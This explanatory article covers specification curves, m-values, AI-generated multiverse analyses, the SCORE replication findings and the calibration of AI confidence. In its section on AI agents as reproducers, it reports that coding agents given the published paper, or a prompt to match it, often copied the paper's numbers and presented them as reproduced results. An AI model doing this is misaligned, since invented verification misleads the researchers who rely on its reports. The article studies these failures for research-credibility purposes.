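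A specification is one complete set of analytical choices. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced the specification curve. To draw one, a researcher lists every specification that is justified, valid and not redundant, runs them all, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, usually above a grid that shows which choices produced each one. The researcher then tests the curve as a whole, for example by shuffling the exposure among the participants and redrawing the curve several hundred times, then counting how often a shuffled curve is as extreme as the real one. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies this method to three findings and reports that one is robust, one is weak and one is not robust at all.

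| Tool | What it originally varied | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration of effects | Adjustment variables | Ratio of high to low estimates, and whether the direction changes |
| Multiverse analysis | Exclusions and coding of the raw data | The p-value from every version of the dataset |
| Specification curve | Any reasonable choice | All estimates in order, with one test for the whole set |

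People now use these names loosely, but there is disagreement about whether to vary the adjustment variables. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) quote a warning from an earlier version of the specification-curve paper that analyses with and without certain covariates are "different answers to different questions" and usually don't belong in a robustness test. Vibration of effects consists entirely of comparing such analyses. The warning is clearly right about body weight in the juice cohort, where adjusting changes the estimand. It is less helpful when nobody knows which variables are confounders, which is common in research on diet.

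Changing the adjustment variables also leaves out the uncertainty from measurement error. Klau and colleagues added random error to the NHANES variables and reran one model 1,000 times. For three of the four exposures they present in detail, the hazard ratios varied more across these runs than across all 8,192 models. The noisy versions of continuous variables had correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 with the recorded ones, higher than most food questionnaires achieve. In simulations with up to 200,000 people, the variation from both adjustment choices and measurement error remained substantial.

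### Red meat in 1,208 analyses

In *Grilling the Data*, Wang, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2024) drew a specification curve for unprocessed red meat and death from any cause. They found 70 different methods of analysis in 15 publications on 24 cohorts. Combining the choices in every defensible way would have produced about a quadrillion specifications, so they took a random sample and ran 1,208 of them on data from 10,661 NHANES participants.

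The median hazard ratio was 0.94, meaning a slightly lower death rate among people who ate more red meat, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.83 to 1.05. MDedge's *Is Red Meat Healthy?*, a commentary on the study, gives the full range as 0.51 to 1.75. A researcher who ran one of these analyses could therefore have reported anything from a 49% lower death rate to a 75% higher one. Only 48 of the 1,208 results were statistically significant, of which 40 linked eating more red meat to a lower death rate and eight to a higher one.

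Zeraatkar told the commentary's author that 4% is about what one would expect if red meat had no effect. That is true on average, but the analyses all used the same people, so they were not independent tests. If there were no effect, most datasets would give almost no significant results and a few would give hundreds, so the 4% is weak evidence by itself. The joint test accounts for this dependence, and Sensible Medicine's *The Definitive Analysis of Observational Studies* reports that the test's p-values were high.

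So these data contain no good evidence that red meat affects the death rate, but they don't show that it is harmless. The errors in NHANES's dietary recalls are large enough to hide a modest effect in every specification. The published estimates the researchers started from had a median of 1.14, according to MDedge. Selective publication could explain why that is higher than 0.94, but so could the other cohorts' different participants and better diet measurements.

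### The m-value

A specification curve shows a whole distribution, but a reader often wants to know where one published result falls in it. Miao and colleagues, who ran the experiment with opposing personas, propose the m-value for this purpose:

m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

Here D is the fixed dataset, and A is an analysis path drawn at random from the defensible ones. T(D, A) is the result of running that path on the data, and t₀ is the reported result. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of defensible analyses whose result is at least t₀ and the share whose result is at most t₀.

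In the red meat curve, a quarter of the analyses gave a hazard ratio of 1.05 or more. A paper reporting 1.05 would therefore have an m-value of 0.5, which is unremarkable. A paper reporting 1.75, the highest of the 1,208 results, would have an m-value of about 0.002.

An m-value compares the reported result with the results of other analyses that someone could have run on the same data. A p-value instead compares it with the results that the same analysis would give on other datasets that chance could have produced if there were no effect. Because an m-value involves no null hypothesis, a small one shows only that the reported result is unusual among the alternatives, and is not evidence for or against an effect. If analysts chose their analyses at random, each m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of them would be below 0.05.

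Miao and colleagues suggest interpreting the p-value and m-value together. They call a result with a small p-value and an unremarkable m-value a "robust signal". If both are small, they call the result "analysis-fragile", because it depends on an unusual choice of analysis.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

The formula requires a distribution of defensible analyses, which human researchers rarely record. The ordinary bootstrap estimates sampling error by redrawing the data many times. The Agentic Bootstrap redraws the analysis instead, using AI agents. For the question of whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, it worked as follows:

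1. A language model wrote three researcher personas, one opposed to immigration, one in favour of it, and one with no stated view.
2. Twenty agents ran with each persona, in the same ten-round format as before, and fitted roughly 6,000 specifications in total.
3. The system logged every specification, including those that the agents did not choose to report.
4. Other AI agents criticised and repaired the analyses, then rejected any with a major methodological error. This left 4,392.
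5. Miao and colleagues sorted the 4,392 results and calculated where each human result fell among them.

The 60 runs cost about $100, and the same set of results can serve for every paper on the question.

The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned 0.040, while the 95% confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average. The choice of analysis therefore created a range about 2.8 times as wide as the one readers normally see. In z-statistics, the range ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so it included significant results in both directions. The median estimate was close to zero, and 71% of the estimates were negative.

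Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. A share above 5% is expected in this group because significant results are more extreme by definition, but the share among the agents' own significant results was only 16.7%.

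They interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, which may be right, but the two sets of analyses also differ in other ways. The agents' analyses had been repaired, including their standard errors, while the human ones were used as reported. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, and a standard error that is too small can produce such a value without any selection. About a fifth of the human analyses also used types of model the agents never tried. Finally, the 897 analyses from 42 teams are far from independent, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

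A wide distribution also makes the m-value very lenient. Z-statistics of 2.5 and −5 are both significant, and both fall inside the agents' 95% range. With a cut-off of 0.05 for each measure, one team could report that immigration raises support for welfare and another that immigration lowers it, and both results would count as robust signals.

### When every analysis has the same flaw

In one version of the juice cohort, juice has no effect, but juice drinkers exercise less and nobody recorded exercise. An AI analyst reports a risk ratio of 1.20. To check it, agents run 1,000 defensible analyses that differ in their age groups, exclusions and statistical models. None of them can adjust for exercise, so 95% of the results fall between, say, 1.17 and 1.23.

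The specification curve is then narrow and almost flat. The true ratio is 1.00, but the result is excellent on both measures. About half of the results are above 1.20, so the m-value is close to 1, and the p-value is still below one in a million.

Neither running more agents nor stricter review would help. Miao and colleagues told reviewers not to fail an analysis for "limitations any reasonable analysis of this observational survey data would share". This rule is sensible, because reviewers might otherwise have to reject everything, but it means that a confounder missing from the data can never count against a result. Their variance formula has the same limitation, because it adds the variation due to sampling to the variation due to the choice of analysis, and an error common to every analysis contributes to neither.

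In real data, most models can agree on a result that is probably wrong. Tierney, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery in observational biomedical data*, fitted 10,000 models to each of five well-known associations. The most consistent association was between carrots and eyesight, with about 94% of the models linking eating more carrots to worse vision. Hardly anyone believes that carrots damage the eyes. A likelier explanation is that people with poor sight eat more carrots, or that people who eat more carrots differ from those who eat fewer in some way that few of the models captured.

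A flaw shared by every model can also hide a real effect. Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, but in the same study, 46% of the models linked taking it to higher blood pressure and 54% to lower. People take lisinopril because their blood pressure is high, and NHANES examines each person only once, so no model could compare people who had the same blood pressure before treatment. The disagreement between models correctly indicated that the association was unreliable, but a reader who took the middle of the distribution as the answer would have concluded that the drug has no effect on blood pressure.

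### When the right analysis looks extreme

Now suppose the juice cohort does contain good exercise data, from step counters that only some participants wore. Most analysts ignore these data because using them means dropping many people. Of 1,000 analyses, 20 use the step counts and get a ratio near 1.00, while the other 980 get about 1.20. A paper that reports 1.00 has an m-value of 2 × 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04, which makes it look as if somebody searched for an analysis that gave that result.

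The share of good analyses can shrink very quickly as decisions and options are added. Del Giudice and Gangestad consider five decisions, each with a better and a worse option. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the figure is 0.4%. If that one combination also gives the most extreme result, its m-value is about 0.06 with two options per decision and 0.008 with three. They warn that a huge multiverse can become a "black hole" that swallows a true effect while seeming exhaustive.

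Del Giudice and Gangestad use the example of a specification curve by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The curve included more than 15,000 measures of well-being made from single questions or combinations of a few. For one 25-question questionnaire, Del Giudice and Gangestad put the reliability (the share of variation that is signal rather than noise) at 0.80 for the full scale but about 0.14 for a single question. Under the usual formula, a correlation measured with one question would be only about 42% as large as with the full scale. Orben and Przybylski concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues objected to some of the choices, drew their own curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial association between social media use and lower well-being in girls.

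A small m-value can mean that an analyst searched for a result or that the analyst knew something the others didn't. It is therefore a good reason to ask why the analyst made an unusual choice, but weak grounds for rejecting the answer.

### Who decides which analyses count

The dispute over teenagers shows that the choice of what to include can determine the conclusion. Del Giudice and Gangestad would put two options in the same multiverse only if there are principled reasons to consider them equivalent, and would treat uncertain cases as exploratory. Rohrer and colleagues reply that uncertain cases are probably common in social science, and that researchers who have not preregistered could decide which options are equivalent after seeing which support their result.

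Miao and colleagues let reviewers decide which analyses to count, and the reviewers accepted any that a competent researcher could defend. This minimum standard removes bad analyses but gives a barely acceptable one the same weight as the best one available.

It also lets in analyses that address different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe Katrin Auspurg's critique of an earlier multiverse analysis that had found very large variation. Once she fixed a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced most of the variation. The immigration study may have the same problem. Its specifications covered six kinds of welfare, from health care to housing, and measured immigration as either a stock or a flow, and both choices were among the best predictors of whether an estimate was positive. Some of the 2.8-fold widening therefore probably reflects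 different questions, not uncertainty about the answer to a single question. Fixing the estimand did not remove the persona gap, but the 2.8 figure comes from analyses without a fixed estimand.

Another objection is that the distribution depends on the AI model and the personas. Miao and colleagues accept this and say that anyone who reports an m-value should also report how they produced it. They also rebuilt the distribution with Codex instead of Claude Code. The two sets of m-values for the human analyses had a rank correlation of 0.93 and agreed in 93% of cases on whether the m-value was below 0.05.

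The rank correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. An m-value falls as a result gets further from the middle of the distribution, so any two distributions with roughly the same middle will give the human results nearly the same ranking, even if one is twice as wide. The agreement on verdicts is better evidence, although two sets that each flagged 13.5% of the results at random would agree on 77% of them. Neither check tested different personas.

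The hardest objection to answer is that an m-value counts analyses as if each were equally likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues cite a survey of multiverse displays that calls this the "illusion of probability". If 90% of analyses give a positive result, that may only mean that one habit of analysis is common, not that the effect is 90% likely to be positive. The survey's alternative is to treat every result from a justified analysis as possible and ignore how often it occurs. For red meat, that would mean treating every result from 0.51 to 1.75 as possible, which is of little use to someone deciding what to eat.

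Miao and colleagues respond that an m-value is always relative to a declared distribution of analyses. That makes the m-value well defined, but a reader who thinks the distribution is full of poor analyses has no reason to care where a result falls among them.

### Choices that nobody listed

All these methods can vary only the choices that a person or an agent thought of. Miao and colleagues' agents received a list of seven kinds of choices to vary, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. The list doesn't mention how to handle missing answers.

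*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that finds analysts' choices by reading the code of finished analyses. Language models break each script into decisions and group those that do the same thing but have different names. Two options are alternatives at the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script. The researchers applied the system to 204 of the AI analyses of red cards in football that Bertran and colleagues had collected, and to 19 by human teams.

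ForkSCOPE found 317 decision points. It recovered at least 91% of the 11 that Bertran and colleagues had listed by hand. But their list omitted 60% of the decision points that analysts reached most often, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

Most forks made little difference or came up rarely. Balaji and colleagues call 17 forks pivotal, because at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were split. How an AI analyst calculated the standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with whether it declared the hypothesis supported. The treatment of players with no skin-tone rating ranked third. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random. The forks also predicted the verdicts much better than the size of the estimated effect.

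Between 7% and 9% of the decisions in the code did not appear in the written report. That figure is uncertain because it roughly doubled when the researchers used a different Claude model to compare the code with the text. The number of forks also varied, from 281 to 317 across repeated runs on identical input, although all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one full run of the system appeared again in a second. Finding out what the agents had chosen cost $804, several times as much as generating a set of analyses.

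ForkSCOPE shows users which analysis choices matter but hides the direction in which each option moves the result, to make it harder for them to pick options that give the conclusion they want. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested it with users.

### How people read many results at once

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested a similar display on 48 people who knew some statistics. Participants answered questions about two datasets, one on whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and one on fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. They gave their best guess and a range of plausible values, looked at AI-generated results, and then answered again. For one dataset, they saw the result of a single analysis, always the highest or lowest of nine. For the other, they saw either three or all nine results in a specification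 curve.

The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess towards an extreme result, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). Seeing several analyses reduced this shift by 0.28 (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). Final guesses also tended to be closer to the median of the nine analyses. Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference, although the groups were too small to be sure. The benefit over seeing a typical single result is probably smaller, because the single result in this experiment was always extreme.

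People rarely thought of alternatives without help. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or model. This is a good reason for an AI analyst to show alternatives automatically, as few users will ask for an option they haven't thought of.

However, the participants' ranges of plausible values widened by only about 2% of the scale, and the data are compatible with no widening. Some participants said they had settled on the median, others had looked for the one correct analysis, and one had chosen the analysis closest to their own beliefs. So most people seem to have used the display to pick a better single number rather than to become less certain. The median may be a better guess than an extreme when the analyses have unrelated flaws. But in the juice cohort with no data on exercise, all the analyses share a flaw, because none of them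 can adjust for exercise. The median there would be 1.20, and a reader who saw nine analyses agree on it would see even less reason to doubt it.

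## What the replication record says about checking claims

Every analysis on a specification curve uses data from the same people, so only new data can show whether the result would appear in other people. Researchers who study the reliability of science therefore distinguish three checks. A result is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result, and replicable if a test of the same question on new data gives a similar result.

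### One diet study, three ways to fail

Suppose a paper reports a survey of 400 adults in which people who eat nuts every day have blood pressure 4 points lower than people who don't. Here are three things that could be wrong with the paper and, for each one, the difference in blood pressure that each check would find.

| What went wrong | Original code, same people | Other analyses, same people | New survey |
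|---|---|---|---|
| The authors archived an early draft of their code, which drops everyone over 60 | 1 point | 3 to 5 points | 4 points |
| Nut eaters earn more, and the authors did not adjust for income | 4 points | 0 to 4 points | 4 points |
| By chance, the survey reached nut eaters with unusually low blood pressure | 4 points | 3 to 5 points | 0 points |

Each claim passes two of the three checks and fails the third. The paper with the wrong code has the best-supported finding of the three, yet it is the only one a reviewer would reject after running the code. The finding from the paper that ignores income replicates in a new survey, because nut eaters there probably earn more too.

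### What SCORE found

The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a project that applied all three checks to the same body of research. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, coordinated much of the work. Its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the project's 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018.

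Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers sampled in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), so most were never tested for reproducibility. The researchers tested 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had to rebuild from public sources such as census records. Of these, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. A result counted as approximately reproduced if every figure came within 15% of the published one and the p-value within 0.05. This is a lenient standard for p-values, since a published 0.04 could come out as 0.08 and still pass.

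When researchers had the original data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, but only 38% did when they had to rebuild the dataset. Many of the failures may therefore reflect missing instructions rather than wrong results. Data sharing also varies widely by field. Miske and colleagues obtained data for about 54% of papers in political science and 3% in education.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) extended the many-analyst approach from single questions to a random sample of 100 studies. At least five researchers reanalysed the data for each claim, using their own best judgement. The study compared their answers using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual values. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original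 effect, and 57% came within 0.20. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, those tolerances are 0.75 and 3 points, so a reanalysis that shrank the nut effect from 4 points to 1 would still fall within the wider one.

The original conclusions held up better than the numerical results. In 74% of reanalyses, the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or an unclear one and 2% found the opposite. All the reanalysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80.

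About 57% of individual reanalyses fell within the wider tolerance, but all the reanalyses of a study did so in only 23% of studies. The New York Times (2026) misreported the 57% as the share of cases in which all five teams got roughly the original result.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data. In 49% of papers, the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, equivalent to explaining about 1% of the variation in an outcome instead of about 6%. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected only positive findings, some of which had looked large partly by chance.

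The 51% that failed to replicate may include true findings. Most of the replications had ample power to detect an effect as large as the original, but the true effects may be much smaller. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 people would detect it only about two times in three. However, about 10% of the papers had a significant result in the opposite direction when replicated. If there were no effect, chance would produce such a result about 2.5% of the time, so many of those cases probably had another cause, such as a difference between the two populations.

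The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which lets the original finding count towards its own confirmation.

### How little one check predicts another

SCORE gives journals that can't afford replications little reason to rely on a cheaper check instead. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the three measures in pairs and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Even the strongest is modest. If half of all claims passed each of two checks, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that a claim that passed one had a 65% chance of passing the other, compared with 35% for a claim that failed the first.

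The negative correlations don't show that passing one check counts against a claim. Whether SCORE tested a claim's robustness depended partly on whether the claim had reproduced, so Abatayo and colleagues warn that their estimate of the correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong. The number of claims that went through more than one check also limits the precision of all these figures.

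Still, the correlations should be weak if the checks catch different mistakes. A paper usually fails to reproduce because of a coding slip or poor record-keeping, and neither has much to do with whether the original sample was lucky. Ranking education and economics by reproducibility would also have put them in the wrong order for replicability. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%), though the uncertainty around all these figures is wide.

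### Forecasting which findings will replicate

If no easier check can replace a replication, people may still be able to predict its result. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that SCORE tested for collecting such predictions. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on the results of replications, so the market price served as a forecast. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim under a structured procedure. The markets were right in 78% of cases and the groups in 76%, compared with about half for always giving the same answer. Each figure comes from the scoring measure that suited that method best, so both are somewhat inflated.

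None of SCORE's three machine methods, which included a prediction market with bots as traders, was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. A partial explanation is that their designers had built them to predict experts' ratings rather than replication outcomes.

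Newer systems have done better. In 2025 the center opened a public competition for automated forecasts. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures:

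| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

The jump in round 2 came after the center released the outcomes from round 1 as training data. In round 3 the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and the teams' most confident forecasts were much too confident. This suggests that what the systems had learned from SCORE carried over only partly to a neighbouring field. But with 41 claims, each team's top-rated fifth contained only about eight, so luck could explain much of the decline. The table also uses each team's best model, which overstates the teams' performance in every round.

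The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets consistent scores below 0.20 as the target for practical use. This target is not demanding, since a forecaster could score about 0.20 by answering either 72% or 28% every time and being right 72% of the time. Even so, people don't clearly meet it. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), prediction markets scored 0.220 on a pooled set of replications and tended to be too optimistic. Predictive power, a simple measure that estimates the chance of success from the original study's statistics, scored 0.216 at almost no cost.

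SCORE's conclusion about machines is therefore too strong. Automated systems can now identify claims that are more likely to replicate, but not accurately enough to replace replication. The center's reports on the competition don't identify the models that the teams used, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to current language models.

### AI agents as reproducers

Language models have made far more progress on the check that takes the least effort, which is reproducing a paper's results from its own data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Each agent received a paper's data and code, without the title or authors' names, and had to produce a specific result such as a regression coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4%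 of the tasks right. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%, partly because it often failed to get old code to run.

A year earlier, *REPRO-Bench* (2025) had asked agents to read social science papers and rate their reproducibility on a four-point scale. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 36.6% on it. Comparing the two scores exaggerates the progress, because the newer benchmark is easier. Except for ten tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times. A score of 93.4% therefore shows that an agent can rerun a working analysis, but not that it would notice a broken one.

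The ten exceptions each lacked data or code that the analysis needed, so the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from those materials. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents the published paper, first alone and then with a confirmatory prompt, which told them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agents correctly recognised that the result was not reproducible.

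| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

When the agents went wrong, they tended to take numbers from the paper and present them as results. Each percentage is based on 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each). Claude Code recognised the problem 19 times with the paper alone and 21 times with the prompt added, so for this agent the harm came from seeing the paper. For Codex, the prompt seems to have done most of the harm, reducing its count from 27 to 18.

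On the full set of tasks, however, Codex was more accurate with the same prompt, scoring 74.1% compared with 65.4% when it had the paper but not the prompt, because it gave up less often. Anyone choosing a prompt by overall accuracy would have picked the one that led to more invented results.

Anyone using an agent to check a result should therefore hide the published answer from it. Removing the numbers may not be enough if the agent can recognise the study. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names. Without this information, they scored 88.9% and 76.5% respectively.

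In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) set Claude Opus 4.7 a task closer to a robustness check. They gave it the claim, the paper and a dataset for each of 180 SCORE studies, but not the original code. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time.

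Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with SCORE's human reanalysts on 82 of the studies. The model's conclusions matched the original ones in 95% of these studies, and the reanalysts' conclusions matched in 83%. Higher agreement is not necessarily better, because a robustness check is useful only if it can produce a different result. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones but at only 0.11 with the reanalysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model may have taken a narrower approach that stayed closer to the published analysis.

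Their other tests don't settle whether it did. Giving the model only the abstract hardly changed how often it matched the original effect size, but the abstract still contained the claim, including the direction of the effect. Asking the model to be supportive or sceptical also made little difference, which is reassuring. Such hints had little effect in most of the experiments on AI analysts too.

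### What carries over to diet research and to AI

SCORE studied people's behaviour, mostly in fields far from nutrition, and all its papers predate AI analysts. Whether a lesson from SCORE carries over depends on what caused the result behind it.

Effects shrank in SCORE partly because journals prefer significant findings. That kind of selection inflates effects in any field, and an AI analyst that reports only its significant results inflates them too. The amount of shrinkage will differ, though, because half of SCORE's original studies had about 200 participants or fewer, and chance inflates the results of small studies much more than those of a cohort with 500,000.

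Large samples help less with robustness. Aczel and colleagues found no sign that reanalyses of larger datasets stayed closer to the original result. Only 28% of their reanalyses of observational studies came within the narrow tolerance, compared with 44% for experiments. Most evidence on diet and chronic disease is observational, so there is little reason to expect it to be more robust than the research in SCORE. The spread of the 1,208 red meat analyses also suggests that it isn't.

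The replication rate of 49% applies much less well to other sets of claims. It depends on which claims researchers chose to test, and SCORE's claims had already passed human judgement and peer review. The search of 10,000 food-disease pairs produced 50 real associations and 495 flukes. If somebody retested all 545 with the same 50% power, about 25 of the real associations and 12 of the flukes would come out significant in the same direction, a replication rate of about 7%.

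Replication also involves different work in the two fields. A psychologist can often recruit new participants within weeks, but an epidemiologist replicating a ten-year cohort study usually has to use another existing cohort, whose participants probably filled in a similar questionnaire.

AI-generated findings should be much more reproducible than SCORE's papers, since an agent can save its data and code with no extra effort, though an auditor would still have to confirm that the saved code is what the agent ran. Robustness checks cost only a couple of dollars a run, but new participants cost as much as ever. Readers will therefore see many AI findings that have passed reproducibility and robustness checks but have never been tested with new participants. SCORE's weak correlations are a good reason not to treat the first two checks as a substitute for that test.

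### A confounded result replicates

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, told The New York Times that "Science determines what's true based on replication." This is nearly right for randomised experiments, because each new study assigns people to groups afresh, but it can be badly wrong for cohort studies.

Suppose inactivity explains the whole risk ratio of 1.20 in the juice cohort. A second team then recruits another 100,000 adults from the same country and runs the same analysis. Juice drinkers in the new cohort are also less active, so the expected ratio is again 1.20, and the chance of a significant result in the same direction is above 99.9%.

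By contrast, if juice does raise the risk from 5% to 6%, a randomised trial with 1,000 people in each group would detect this only about one time in six. Someone who judged claims only by whether they replicate would trust the false causal claim and reject the true one.

Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that original and replication studies "may share confounds, faulty measures or other design weaknesses". Agreement between such studies can last a long time in diet research. Nine major studies agreed about carotenoids and lung cancer, but their agreement gave no indication that beta-carotene pills would harm smokers.

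Across a whole search, most findings can replicate even when few are causal. In the version of the food search with 100 causal pairs and 5,000 associated only through confounding, an AI analyst using a very large cohort detects all 5,100, plus 245 flukes among the other 4,900 pairs at the usual threshold. In a second cohort of the same size and with the same confounding, all 5,100 replicate, as do about six of the flukes. The replication rate is about 96%, nearly twice SCORE's, but the share of findings that are causal rises only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

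The version without confounding had a replication rate of only about 7%, yet more of its findings (about 9%) were true. A field's replication rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of its causal claims are right, unless its studies are randomised or have dealt with confounding in some other way. Better forecasts of replication wouldn't help, because a perfect forecaster would give each of the 5,000 confounded pairs a probability close to 100%.

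New data can expose confounding if the confounder behaves differently in the new population. In a country where half of juice drinkers and half of non-drinkers are inactive, both groups would have the same risk of diabetes and the ratio would be 1.00. That result would be hard to explain if juice caused the disease. Replicators normally avoid such populations because they try to match the original study as closely as possible, so researchers who want to test for bias have to look for a population that differs in this way.

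## How an AI system should report its uncertainty

Until researchers find such a population, nobody will know whether the juice result is causal, so an AI analyst that reports it should also say how likely the causal claim is to be true. It could give a probability, such as 70%. Such probabilities are usually tested for calibration, which means that they match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a system is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims it rates at 70% are true.

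### What calibration leaves out

A system can be well calibrated and still often be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time would be more accurate but worse calibrated.

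To be useful, a system must also give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, an ability that forecasters call discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Careful wording doesn't guarantee that an AI system's confidence is justified. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes calibration from "faithful calibration", the match between how decisive a model's wording is and how confident the model is internally. A model that is sure of everything and writes firmly is faithfully calibrated even if half of its claims are false. If an AI analyst instead puts "may" in front of every finding, readers can't tell which findings to doubt.

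A narrow confidence interval is no substitute either, because it allows only for chance.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The replication competition used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a system rates four claims at 90%, 70%, 70% and 20%, and the first two turn out true and the others false. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 0.16.

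Now suppose the system's evidence really supports 70% for some claim, but it is free to state any probability q. Its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when q is 0.7, so an honest report of 70% gives the best expected score, 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, and so does hedging to 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the probability one actually believes is the only way to get the best expected score.

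Some scoring rules that look sensible reward overstated confidence. Suppose a system believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, and lower scores are better. If the score were the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of the gap squared, reporting 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, and claiming 100% would have 0.30. A system trained on that rule would learn to state certainty whenever a claim was more likely true than not.

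### How good models' stated confidence is

A language model's confidence can show up in the probabilities it assigns to successive pieces of text, in a percentage it states, or in behaviour such as hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another. Readers of an AI analyst's report usually see only the wording and the stated percentages.

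The confidence percentages that small models state are almost useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Much larger models also did badly when asked to predict the results of new experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 such questions in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models dated from late 2025 and included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They were right 14% to 26% of the time, and the experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about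 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

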